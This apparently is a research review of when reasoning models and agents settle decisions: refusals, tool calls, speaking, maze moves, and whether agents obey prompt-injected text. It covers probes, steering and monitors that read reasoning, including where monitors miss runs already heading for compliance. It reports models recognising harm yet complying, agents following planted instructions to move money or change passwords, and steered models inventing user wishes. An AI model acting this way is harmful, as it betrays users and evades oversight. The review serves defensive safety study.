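In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models in which the change seems to come much later. They trained a linear probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In several reasoning models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's "refusal score" rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed about as high as in safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the *refusal cliff*. Safer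 models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

They interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but it may only show that the model recognised harm. In the probe's training data, all the refusals answered harmful requests and all the ordinary answers came from harmless conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect a harmful subject. If so, the score reflects the model's framing of the request during the reasoning, and its decision at the closing tokens, just before the answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found a similar shift in chat models. Under either interpretation, these models recognised the harm and still complied.

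The researchers propose that a small set of attention heads, mostly in the deeper layers, causes this collapse by bringing information from earlier in the text to the closing tokens and lowering the refusal score there. Silencing about 3% of the heads reduced the share of harmful responses to below 10%, so these heads affect the decision. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often, which suggests that something in the later reasoning contributes to the collapse.

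Because silencing heads can damage other abilities, Yin and colleagues propose retraining instead. From a safety dataset of about 40,000 examples, they selected the 700 with the largest drop in refusal score. Training two distilled DeepSeek models on these reduced harmful responses on one benchmark from about 32% to between 3% and 5%, and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by about one percentage point. Training on the full dataset reduced harmful responses to between 1% and 2.5%. It is less clear that the improvement came from choosing examples by the size of the drop. The other selection methods compared used at least 5,600 examples, and in *Self-Jailbreaking* a random sample of 50 worked.

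The prompt can settle the outcome even when the collapse comes late. Hauke and colleagues' study of Gemma-3-27B, a chat model, offers a comparison. Descriptions of the model's activations rarely revealed a refusal while it was reading the prompt. Once it began to write, they showed a refusing stance for all 14 requests it refused and none of the six it complied with. The researchers infer that the model commits to refusing only as it generates its answer. But they had the model always pick its highest-scoring token, so the same prompt would have produced the same answer every time, and the outcome was already settled before the model began to write.

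The opening of the reasoning may also determine whether the cliff occurs. Yin and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model whose first sentence often settled the outcome in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment. To test whether some openings reliably lead to the cliff, researchers would have to restart the model from points just before it and count how often the model still refuses.

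### Why the refusal studies seem to disagree

Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning rarely changes a refusal, and Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that it has a causal influence. Both conclusions can be true of the same model. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 prompts, never refuses another 45, and refuses the last 10 half the time, depending on the first sentence of its reasoning. The read-time share over all 100 prompts is 0.9, and a perfect probe at the end of the prompt would have an AUROC of 0.995. Someone who studied only the last 10 prompts would find a read-time share of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

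Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, including many that a model treats the same way every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence experiment used only prompts that the model treated inconsistently. The averages better describe a model's typical behaviour, but the inconsistently treated prompts are more useful for learning whether reasoning can change an outcome. Models also differ in which prompts they treat inconsistently, as with identity theft and surrogacy, so a fixed set of "borderline" requests would not test every model equally well.

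The studies also agree more about timing than their conclusions suggest. Ri and colleagues found that outcomes varied little once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, which would usually include the first sentence. For the prompts that the distilled model handles inconsistently, the explanation that fits best is that the outcome depends on that first sentence. The prompt alone doesn't settle the outcome, because another run can go the other way, and deliberation doesn't either, because the model has not yet considered any reason for or against helping. GPT-OSS-20B comes closer to deliberating on the prompts it handles inconsistently, but settling gradually doesn't by itself show that it weighs reasons well.

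Finally, an outcome that rarely changes under resampling can still be easy to change with outside intervention. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* reports a test with models that reason about images and text. Given adversarial prompts, three of these models almost never produced a safe next reasoning step, even in 20 samples. After the researchers added the words "Wait, think safely", two samples could be enough to get a safe step.

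Adding the reminder whenever a separate safety model flagged a step cut harmful responses from 63% to 6% in one model and from 69% to 6% in another, on different benchmarks. Reminders in the first few steps were enough for most of this reduction, but the researchers did not test reminders that began later, so it is unknown whether those would also work.

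## Acting or holding back

A model can hold back by refusing. An *agent*, a model connected to software that lets it act, can also leave a tool unused or stay silent in a conversation. To call a tool, such as a search engine or a volume control, the model writes the tool's name and settings in a fixed format, and the software runs it. Three studies from 2026 looked for the moment when an agent decides what to do. One places it before the reasoning, one at the very end and one about halfway through.

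### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, argue that the choice comes before the reasoning. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and lists of tools. In their main benchmark, When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no tool fits. Their second benchmark, built from BFCL, mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none can. They trained linear probes on the model's activations just before the first reasoning token to predict whether it would call a tool.

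The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The signal weakened about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect again by the end. The dip resembles the valley that Ri and colleagues found in refusals, and may have the same cause, since mid-sentence activations mostly reflect the next word.

The early reading pointed to the same action as the reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. A probe could reach some of that agreement without distinguishing between cases. A tool call is the correct answer in about 57% of When2Call's cases, so if a model followed the answer key, a probe that always predicted a call would be right more than half the time.

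### What the words give away

Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text baseline, and their prompts contain some obvious clues. The list of tools in When2Call can be empty, which is enough to predict that the model won't call one. The two halves of the other benchmark come from different datasets, so a probe could do well by recognising the dataset.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the text of a request can be enough to identify the right tool. Models had to pick one tool from a list. The researchers averaged the activations for two or three example requests per tool, then matched each new request to the closest average. This often identified the right tool, but on BFCL, a small text encoder given only the request did about as well. On a benchmark with ten similar tools, the encoder scored 75% and the activations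 scored between 43% and 77%, depending on the model.

They also separated the model's choice from the content of the request by shuffling the list of tools, which sometimes changes the model's pick even though the request is the same. A classifier that ignores the order can't tell which pick goes with which order. The last-layer activations of Gemma 3 4B matched the tool picked under the same order 172 times and the one picked under the other order 75 times, so they contained information about the model's own choice. For Qwen3 4B the score was 76 to 76. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92 to 80, which fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

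The same problem arises outside tool use. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier that used only the words of a response detected sycophantic responses with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97. Probes on the activations improved on that by at most 0.08.

Unequal group sizes can also make accuracy misleading. If an agent acts at 13% of its opportunities, a classifier that always predicts inaction is right 87% of the time without having learned anything. AUROC reveals this problem because a constant prediction scores 0.5. Kazei therefore counts only the margin by which a probe beats both a text classifier and a constant guess of the most common outcome.

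### Needing a tool and calling one

Whether a task needs a tool is part of the framing, because it describes the situation the model faces before it decides whether to call one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. The models still overused tools. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

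The title claims more than the evidence supports. Easy tasks involved small sums and famous capitals, while hard ones involved trillions and invented places, so a probe could score well by detecting large numbers and unfamiliar names. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, since the AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 among tasks of the same level. But a probe that detects long sums does not show that the model represents a need for a calculator.

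Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared models' internal signals for needing a tool and for calling one. They counted a tool as necessary if a model failed a question at least once in ten attempts without it. By this measure, four models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 27% to 54% of arithmetic questions and 31% to 42% of factual ones. Probes for need and for calling both worked in many places. But at the last token of the prompt, their directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers, just before the model chose its next token.

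In the two models the researchers traced, the need probe was right for most of the wrong choices, and they conclude that models mostly detect the need but fail to act on it. The design favours this conclusion because they trained the probe to match the true need. The probe will therefore usually be right, and most wrong choices will appear to arise after the model has detected the need. A stronger result is that wrong choices on new arithmetic questions fell from 42% to 9% when the researchers made Qwen3-8B call or not call the calculator as the probe indicated.

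### Pushing the model towards the other choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to test causation. They subtracted the average activations before "no call" runs from the average before "call" runs, then added $\alpha$ times the difference to the model's activations.

In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally reasons that it has no way to play audio and tells the user so. The early probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. With $\alpha = 12$, the model again wrote that the tool adjusts the volume and that the request was about playing music. It then wrote that the user might mean this tool anyway, concluded "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did so.

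At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the model was pushed. (The abstract gives 7% as the lower end.) A control vector of similar size, taken from the unrelated task of judging statements true or false, reversed none. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction and isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

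But the pushes were very large. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would move the average "no call" prompt exactly onto the average "call" prompt. The researchers used values of 4, 8 and 12, and up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on the BFCL questions, where activations are larger. At $\alpha = 4$, which is four times the difference between the two groups' averages, steering reversed at most 16% of decisions.

They also applied the vector both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the experiment can't isolate the state before the reasoning, which their argument is about. Steering worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned than when it answered directly. On When2Call, pushing towards a call succeeded in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the reasoning only reflected a decision already made, it is hard to see why it would make that decision easier to change. Steering may work better with reasoning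 because the push acts on every token of the reasoning and accumulates.

Much gentler steering can work when the model acts immediately after the prompt. Wu and colleagues added 0.7 times the difference between two tools, only at the last token of a prompt that had already begun the tool call. This switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of pairs across eight models, while random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of 210. In the last layer, this amounts to raising the score of the new tool's first word. But in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the tool direction switched more calls than a direction that only raised that score, so it captures part of the choice before the model selects a word.

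### Reasons for a choice the model was pushed into

Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the reasoning with and without steering. If we add up the reversed decisions on which both judges agreed, across both models and benchmarks, the two directions look very different:

| Main change in the reasoning | Pushed into calling a tool | Pushed into not calling |
|---|---|---|
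| Invented facts, settings or wishes of the user | 108 | 4 |
| Noted an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Hesitated at length or wavered | 4 | 61 |
| Argued smoothly for the other action | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

The researchers describe this as rationalisation, which fits the cases where steering pushed the model to make a call. However, the difference between those cases and the ones where it was steered away from calling comes partly from the tasks. The model had originally declined the calls it was pushed to make, often because no tool fitted or some information was missing, so it could hardly make them without inventing something or ignoring a problem. A model steered away from calling can always produce a reason to hold back. Asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched at once. Under steering, it raised doubts about whether the tool also required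 the name of the state, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked the user for more details.

Strong steering may also simply make the reasoning worse. Cox and colleagues steered answers to yes-or-no questions and found that hallucinated reasoning became more common as the steering got stronger. In the tool experiment, one of the runs that resisted steering contains a similar error. The user had asked for an application's name and version. The model first said that it needed a weather tool, which was not on its list, but then correctly concluded that no tool would help.

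These experiments show that a model can write plausible reasons for an action it would not otherwise have taken, but not how often it does so when nobody interferes. In an ordinary run, the same considerations could produce both the early signal and the written reasons.

### When to speak

*Why2Speak* applies stricter controls to a different choice, whether to speak now or stay silent. Mendi and Bent had Qwen3-8B make this choice after reading part of a group conversation. The conversations are synthetic and contain gaps an assistant could fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the decision points.

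Without reasoning, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23%, but the model missed 58% of the moments when it should have spoken. Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version to output its decision immediately. They then probed both versions at the end of the prompt:

| Model | AUROC at the end of the prompt | Text baseline | AUROC after the reasoning |
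|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned to decide at once | 0.997 | 0.621 | no reasoning |

For the reasoning model, the early probe outperforms the text by less than the uncertainty in either figure. The near-perfect score for the fine-tuned version shows that a linear probe at this position can detect a decision when there is one.

Many of the silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue, while the examples that called for speech came from specially written scenarios, so a probe trained on everything could learn to tell the two sources apart. Mendi and Bent therefore tested the probe within each kind of gap, and chose the layer to report without looking at the test data. The early result depends somewhat on the material. The main test used short reconstructed excerpts, but in full conversations a modest early signal rose above the text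 baseline.

It is less clear when the decision forms after that. The AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. Mendi and Bent conclude that the decision forms late. But by the end the model may have written its conclusion, and the probe may be detecting that conclusion. The flat scores before the end are also weak evidence of a late decision, because Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens can miss an answer mid-reasoning that an attention probe detects.

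The kind of gap in the conversation, by contrast, was easier to decode before the reasoning than at the end. A probe choosing among the five kinds was right 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% at the end. Chance is 20%, although probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 29%. So the model seems to represent the kind of gap as soon as it has read the conversation, and to select a course of action later. However, the kind of gap is a property of the text, so some of the early signal may again come from vocabulary.

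To check whether the reasoning affects the decision, Mendi and Bent cut it off halfway, which changed 28% of decisions. As a control, they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. This changed 40% of decisions, mostly towards speaking, which is what this model does when it doesn't reason. Much of the effect of cutting therefore comes from disrupting the format. The difference between the two conditions, about 13 percentage points, is a better estimate of what the content of the first half contributed.

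### Finding a way through a grid

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. At every step it sees the whole grid as text, reasons, and moves left, right, up or down. The researchers studied 1,276 of these decisions. They interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the model choose a move at each one.

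Before any reasoning, the model's eventual move had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a random guess. The difference was partly due to a bias toward moving right. The early probability was 0.66 when the eventual move was to the right and 0.14 when it was up or down. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning.

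In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a clear announcement of the choice in the text, the model's preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier. They counted a sentence as an announcement only if it was a conclusion that named the final move and no later sentence named another, so an attentive reader might often have guessed the choice sooner. The settling point can also be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was a 9% chance that its preference would still change.

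The model's view of its surroundings was steadier than its choice of move. During some decisions, the researchers repeatedly asked the model whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times during these decisions, but any of the six answers became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 cases. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. As in *Why2Speak*, the model can represent its situation correctly while the decision is still open. The six questions cover only its immediate surroundings, though, so a change of move could come from a changed view of the route.

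The sentences in the reasoning follow a similar order. The share describing the grid fell from 68% before the choice settled to 29% afterwards, while the share working on a solution rose from 25% to 45%. This shift was larger than ordinary progress through the reasoning would produce. It is a little odd that so much of the solving comes after the choice has settled, though some of it may be checking, or planning later moves.

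Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's choice. They added a sentence claiming that its second-favourite move was correct, then made it answer immediately. The model switched to that move every time when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in about 10% of cases. However, the model had no chance to recover from the false claim before answering, and Zhou, Rong and Lin's experiment on mathematical problems suggests that it often would have.

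Steering had much less effect. When the researchers added a direction associated with a particular move to the last twelve tokens of the reasoning, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all the activations over those tokens with activations from another decision redirected the move in 21% of cases. These results are compatible with the large effects in the tool experiment, because Esakkiraja and colleagues steered throughout the run, while these researchers steered only a short window near the end.

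### Why the timing differs

The missing text baseline can explain some, but not all, of the gap between the tool study and *Why2Speak*, because the early probe scored above 0.9 for tool calls and 0.664 for speaking even before any correction. The prompts in the tool study probably determine more of the outcome. If the only tool is a volume control, a request to play a song has one sensible response as soon as the model has read the tool list. Whether to interrupt a conversation is a matter of judgement. In the maze, the right move depends on a route with many steps, and such answers are hard to predict in advance, as the earlier ordering puzzles showed.

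The read-time share would test this explanation, but none of the three studies reports it. Okcu and colleagues may already have the data to calculate it. They recorded 3,194 moves on a layout with only 142 possible states, and the model was given only the current state, so each prompt must have recurred more than 20 times on average.

Training also affects when a model decides. In *Why2Speak*, two versions of Qwen3-8B read the same kind of conversation, but the decision could be read almost perfectly at the end of the prompt only in the version trained to answer immediately. We should expect this, because that version has to act on its next token.

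Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, found a related effect in models that choose directions for a car from camera images. A model trained to reason before acting had an F1 score of 72.1. Its score fell to 11.8 when the researchers replaced its reasoning with text that didn't match the scene, and to 16.8 when they only flipped the direction words in its reasoning. A model trained to act first and explain afterwards scored 74.5, and its explanation came too late to influence the action.

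Lin and colleagues acknowledge that those two models differ in their training as well as in the order of their output. A third model, trained on both orders, helps separate the effects of these differences. The same network scored 71.7 when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it acted first. Even when it reasoned first, it relied less on the reasoning text, which added 0.31 to the log-probability of the correct decision, compared with 1.81 in the model trained only to reason first.

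The drop from 72.1 to 11.8 shows that the model follows its reasoning when someone tampers with that reasoning. It doesn't show that the decision was open beforehand, since the image might lead to the same reasoning and the same direction in every ordinary run. How much the model depends on its reasoning also varies with the kind of output. When the same model had to plot a path instead of naming a direction, mismatched reasoning raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

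## Whether an agent treats planted text as an instruction

An agent that reads web pages, e-mails or files has to frame each passage as either information or an instruction. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in that material so that the agent will mistake it for an instruction and do something its user never asked for. The framing here is whether the model represents the passage as an instruction, and the decision is whether the agent carries it out.

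### Detecting planted text as the agent reads it

One proposed defence uses a model's activations to detect how it has framed the material as soon as the material arrives. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded a model's activations at the last token twice, once after the user's request alone and once after the request plus a retrieved passage. A linear probe on the difference between the two recordings separated passages with planted instructions from clean ones with an AUROC of about 0.99 in six models.

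One of their tests keeps most of the vocabulary fixed, which the layer-by-layer studies of harmful requests did not do. A passage contained a question either as a request to answer it or as a remark that readers may be wondering about it. In Phi-3 3.8B, the probe scored only 0.62 and 0.58 at layers 0 and 7, but 0.99 at layer 15. The middle layers therefore seem to distinguish an instruction from a mention of the same question. (A stock phrase introduced every planted request, so wording may still have contributed.)

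In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar signal in agents that use tools over many turns. Just before the agent began its turn, their probes predicted whether the latest tool result contained planted text. Even on types of attack and task absent from training, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 in eight models, the largest of which had 2.8 trillion parameters.

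Much of this signal may come from the text rather than from how the agent interprets it. When Qwen3-8B only read other agents' transcripts, its probe did about as well as the probes on those agents. In *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu et al., 2026), classifiers given only the text detected planted instructions with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99.

Noticing planted text is also different from deciding to follow it. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that their signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the planted task. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 turns in which the probe had correctly flagged planted text. In 47% of them, Qwen3-8B recognised the risk in its reasoning but did nothing to avoid it.

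Gupta and Tembey compared five detectors on two newer models. On Qwen3.6-35B, a probe trained to detect planted text separated failed attacks from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.90, but successful attacks with only 0.64. A detector based on how much attention moves away from the user's request did better on successful attacks (0.95) than on failed ones (0.69). Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant planted text is easy both to recognise and to reject. However, the successful and failed attacks were different texts, so the differences in AUROC may partly reflect wording or length.

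Qin and colleagues trained one probe to detect planted text and another to predict whether the model would follow it, and the two relied on largely different attention heads. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models often represent planted text as if it came from the user. The models followed the planted text 2% of the time when this representation was weakest and 70% of the time when it was strongest.

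These results show that some situations are riskier than others and that the activations reflect this, but not how often the same agent in the same situation would have treated the planted text differently.

### Replaying the moment of reading

Jia and colleagues measured this without relying on a monitor:

1. They ran Qwen3-8B without thinking on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks, and recorded the runs in which it read planted text.
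2. They replayed each run's tool calls up to the step at which the planted text first appeared in the agent's input, and checked that the rebuilt input matched the original exactly.
3. From there they let the agent continue to the end of the task, eight times without thinking and four times with it, and carried out its tool calls in the simulated environment.
4. They counted a run as compliant if the agent then took an action that used one of the attacker's details, such as an account number.

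This gives a chance of compliance for each of 518 situations. The read-time share $V$, calculated from these chances, is the fraction of the outcome variance that lies between situations. $V$ fell from 0.91 without thinking to 0.62 with thinking (95% interval for the drop, 0.22 to 0.38), and the share of situations whose outcome varied between runs rose from 7% to 28%.

Qwen3-8B uses different sampling settings in its two modes by default, so the researchers also ran the non-thinking mode with the thinking mode's settings. On the banking tasks, $V$ only fell from 0.91 to 0.90, so the extra variation comes from the reasoning. Thinking also changed which situations were dangerous. The chances of compliance in the two modes correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.98 when only the sampling settings changed.

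For an agent that acts without thinking, then, detection at reading time could in principle catch almost everything. In 29% of the compliant banking runs, there was no later opportunity, because the agent acted in the same step in which it read the planted text. For the thinking agent, no probe at that position can explain 38% of the variance. The probes and text classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained on other user tasks fell short of the limit. They reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80 at reading time, while a perfect forecast from the situation would have scored 0.83 to 0.99.

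### How the reasoning settles the rest

To see when the remaining variance is settled, the researchers took situations with mixed outcomes and cut each run's reasoning after 30%, 50% and 70% of its length. They let the agent continue four times from each cut. If $q_b(f)$ is the chance that run $b$ ends in compliance, given the fraction $f$ of its reasoning already written, the *determined share* is

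$$D(f) = \frac{\sum_s \text{Var}_b[q_b(f)]}{\sum_s p(s)(1-p(s))}$$

where the variance is taken over the runs $b$ of situation $s$, and $p(s)$ is that situation's overall chance of compliance. Suppose an agent complies half the time in some situation. After most of the reasoning, half of its runs have a 0.9 chance of ending in compliance and the other half a 0.1 chance. The variance of those chances is 0.16, the total to be explained is 0.25, and $D$ is 0.64.

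That is close to what the researchers measured late in the reasoning on the banking tasks. For banking, $V$ with thinking is 0.66, and $D$ at 30% of the reasoning is 0.36. The share of all the variance settled by then, $V + (1-V)D$, is therefore $0.66 + 0.34 \times 0.36$, or about 0.78. The other totals, which Jia and colleagues computed from unrounded values, are:

| Reasoning written | Share of the remaining variance settled, $D$ | Share of all variance settled |
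|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.87 |

The values of $D$ come from only 33 situations and are uncertain by about 0.1 either way. They also don't always rise steadily. In Qwen3-14B, $D$ was 0.30 and 0.32 at the first two cuts and then 0.66.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the reasoning influences the decision and does not just justify one made at reading time. They are right about the mixed situations. If the reasoning had no influence there, runs from the same situation would all keep the same chance of compliance until the agent wrote its tool call, and $D$ would stay at zero. But this is not evidence against early commitment in the other 72% of situations, where all the runs agreed.

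### Safer with thinking, or less safe

The researchers replayed the same situations with other agents, some on only part of the tasks:

| Agent and tasks | Complied, without → with thinking | $V$, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four sets | 42% → 32% | 0.91 → 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% → 69% | 0.81 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% → 51% | 0.53 → 0.30 |
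| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and messaging | 62% → 80% | 0.52 → 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and messaging | 13% → 12% | 0.25 → 0.25 |

Thinking made the two Qwen models safer and Nemotron and Gemini less safe. The read-time share fell in four of the five models, but the evidence is firm only for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron. For Gemini, the interval includes no change, and for Qwen3-14B, the drop is significant only under AgentDojo's stricter definition of a successful attack. All these agents continued from a history that Qwen3-8B had written, which may have made them less consistent than they would be with their own histories.

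In either mode, little about how SmolLM3 would treat the planted text was settled when it read the text. In one run it correctly wrote that the planted request had nothing to do with its task, but in its next call it transferred money to the attacker's account.

Jia and colleagues think reasoning unsettles the outcome most when the agent faces two requests that both look legitimate, because there is less to weigh up when one is plainly an intrusion. With their main attack, which imitates a message from the user, thinking lowered $V$ on the banking tasks by 0.25. With an attack that openly presents itself as an override, $V$ fell by only 0.06, although Qwen3-8B reasoned for about as long. Under the stricter definition of success, the drops were 0.37 and 0.18, which support the explanation less clearly. The researchers did not test it causally, for example by editing the agent's deliberation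 about the two requests.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to stronger agents, because the method requires an agent that complies with planted instructions fairly often. DeepSeek-v4-flash complied in one of 120 runs, which leaves almost no variance to divide. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test, they succeeded in 2% of cases after 15 attempts.

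### Risky situations and risky runs

A monitor that reads the reasoning could in principle know more than one that sees only the situation. As with refusals, the usual AUROC is a poor test of this, because most of its pairs compare different situations. If $\kappa$ is the share of pairs (one compliant run, one resisting run) in which both runs come from the same situation, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \kappa\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\kappa)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

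The first term on the right contains the *within-situation AUROC*, which shows what a monitor knows about the particular run.

On the banking tasks, after 30% of the reasoning, GPT-4o had a pooled AUROC of 0.58 and a within-situation AUROC of 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. When the researchers replaced each of its scores with the average for that situation, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.64. GPT-4o was ranking situations, and the differences in its scores between runs of the same situation were mostly noise. DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking also scored 0.64 at ranking situations, but its within-situation AUROC was 0.74.

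Even the best possible monitor can't score 1, because the reasoning so far doesn't fully determine the outcome. Suppose two runs from the same situation have chances $q_i$ and $q_j$ of ending in compliance, given their reasoning so far. Ranking run $i$ higher is right with probability $q_i(1-q_j)$ and wrong with probability $q_j(1-q_i)$, a difference of $q_i - q_j$. The best possible monitor therefore ranks runs by $q$. Jia and colleagues call its score the *decision ceiling* and estimate it from the four continuations.

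They compared several monitors with this ceiling. Those that read the reasoning were told what the planted instruction was. A *lookahead* monitor instead judged the tool calls in the four continuations, without being told which instruction was planted. These are the within-situation AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on the banking tasks:

| Monitor | 30% of the reasoning | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision ceiling | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
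| DeepSeek-v4-flash without thinking, reads the reasoning | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking, reads the reasoning | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, judges simulated actions | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe on the agent's activations | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Across all settings, the two weak readers (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without thinking) fell significantly short of the ceiling in all 15 comparisons. The strong readers (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with thinking) did so in 3 of 18. With so few situations, though, a strong reader could be well below the ceiling without the gap being statistically significant, and some gaps were as large as 0.17.

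When GPT-5 judged simulated actions, it came within 0.04 of the ceiling in every case. The ceiling was estimated from the same four continuations, so the comparison mainly tests whether the judge can recognise a planted action. GPT-4o often could not, and it scored 0.17 to 0.38 below the ceiling until the researchers told it what had been planted. Another drawback of lookahead is that each check requires several continuations and, if the agent acts over several turns, a safe copy of its environment.

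Probes on the activations did not detect the decision earlier than text classifiers, contrary to Jia and colleagues' prediction. In the first fifth of the reasoning, the differences ranged from 0.07 in favour of the text classifiers to 0.03 in favour of the probes, and none was significant. The probe's lead at 30% in the table did not recur in Qwen3-14B, where the probe scored 0.57 and the word counts scored 0.62. These were linear probes on averaged activations, trained on few runs, so better probes, such as Boppana and colleagues' attention probes, might still detect the decision earlier.

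All these figures somewhat overstate how well the monitors would perform in a live run, because an operator watching one does not know what fraction of the reasoning is complete. On the banking tasks, no monitor that read the reasoning scored above 0.62 after 512 tokens, and the strong ones reached about 0.81 only after 1,024. The median chain was 1,432 tokens long.

### When the text gives no sign

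Weak readers often had access to the evidence they missed. The researchers found 33 banking runs in which the reasoning had settled on compliance by the halfway point. Both weak readers gave 9 of these a low risk score, although 7 of the 9 discussed the planted text. Such discussion is ambiguous evidence of compliance, since most compliant runs and nearly half of the resisting ones in mixed situations discussed the text early on.

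In other runs, the early reasoning gave no sign that the agent would comply. One planted instruction asked the agent to change the password of the user's account. Halfway through, the agent had reasoned about finding last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, but it had not mentioned a password or the planted text. The original run and all four continuations then changed the password. All six monitors that read the reasoning put the risk near zero, while the lookahead judges were almost certain of compliance. Such cases may explain much of what strong readers miss early. After 30% of the reasoning, two strong readers both gave low scores to 15 runs that were already heading for compliance on the banking and messaging tasks. In 9 of these, the reasoning had not yet mentioned the planted text.

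### Changing the reasoning before the agent acts

Jia and colleagues suggest that a defence could intervene during an agent's reasoning, before the outcome is settled, but they did not build one. Dong and colleagues tested a similar defence. Whenever their probe detected planted text, they started the agent's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions. On a set of difficult tasks, the attack success rate fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

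The inserted reasoning provided the protection, since adding it at every turn worked about as well (3.6% and zero). The probe helped by keeping the reasoning out of ordinary turns. Qwen3-8B completed 69% of its normal tasks when the reasoning was added only at turns the probe flagged, compared with 54% when it was always added. A signal that only detects planted text can therefore be useful even though it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

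## Which persona the model adopts

Models represent both who a piece of text comes from and who they are speaking as. In this research, a *persona* is a stable disposition, such as malice, flattery or the helpfulness that developers train into chat models. If a user asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, a chat model normally recommends returning it, but a model with a malicious persona might recommend keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet. In this example, the persona is part of the framing and the advice is the decision.

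A model can also play a role without changing its persona. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites experiments in which a helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not refuse them.

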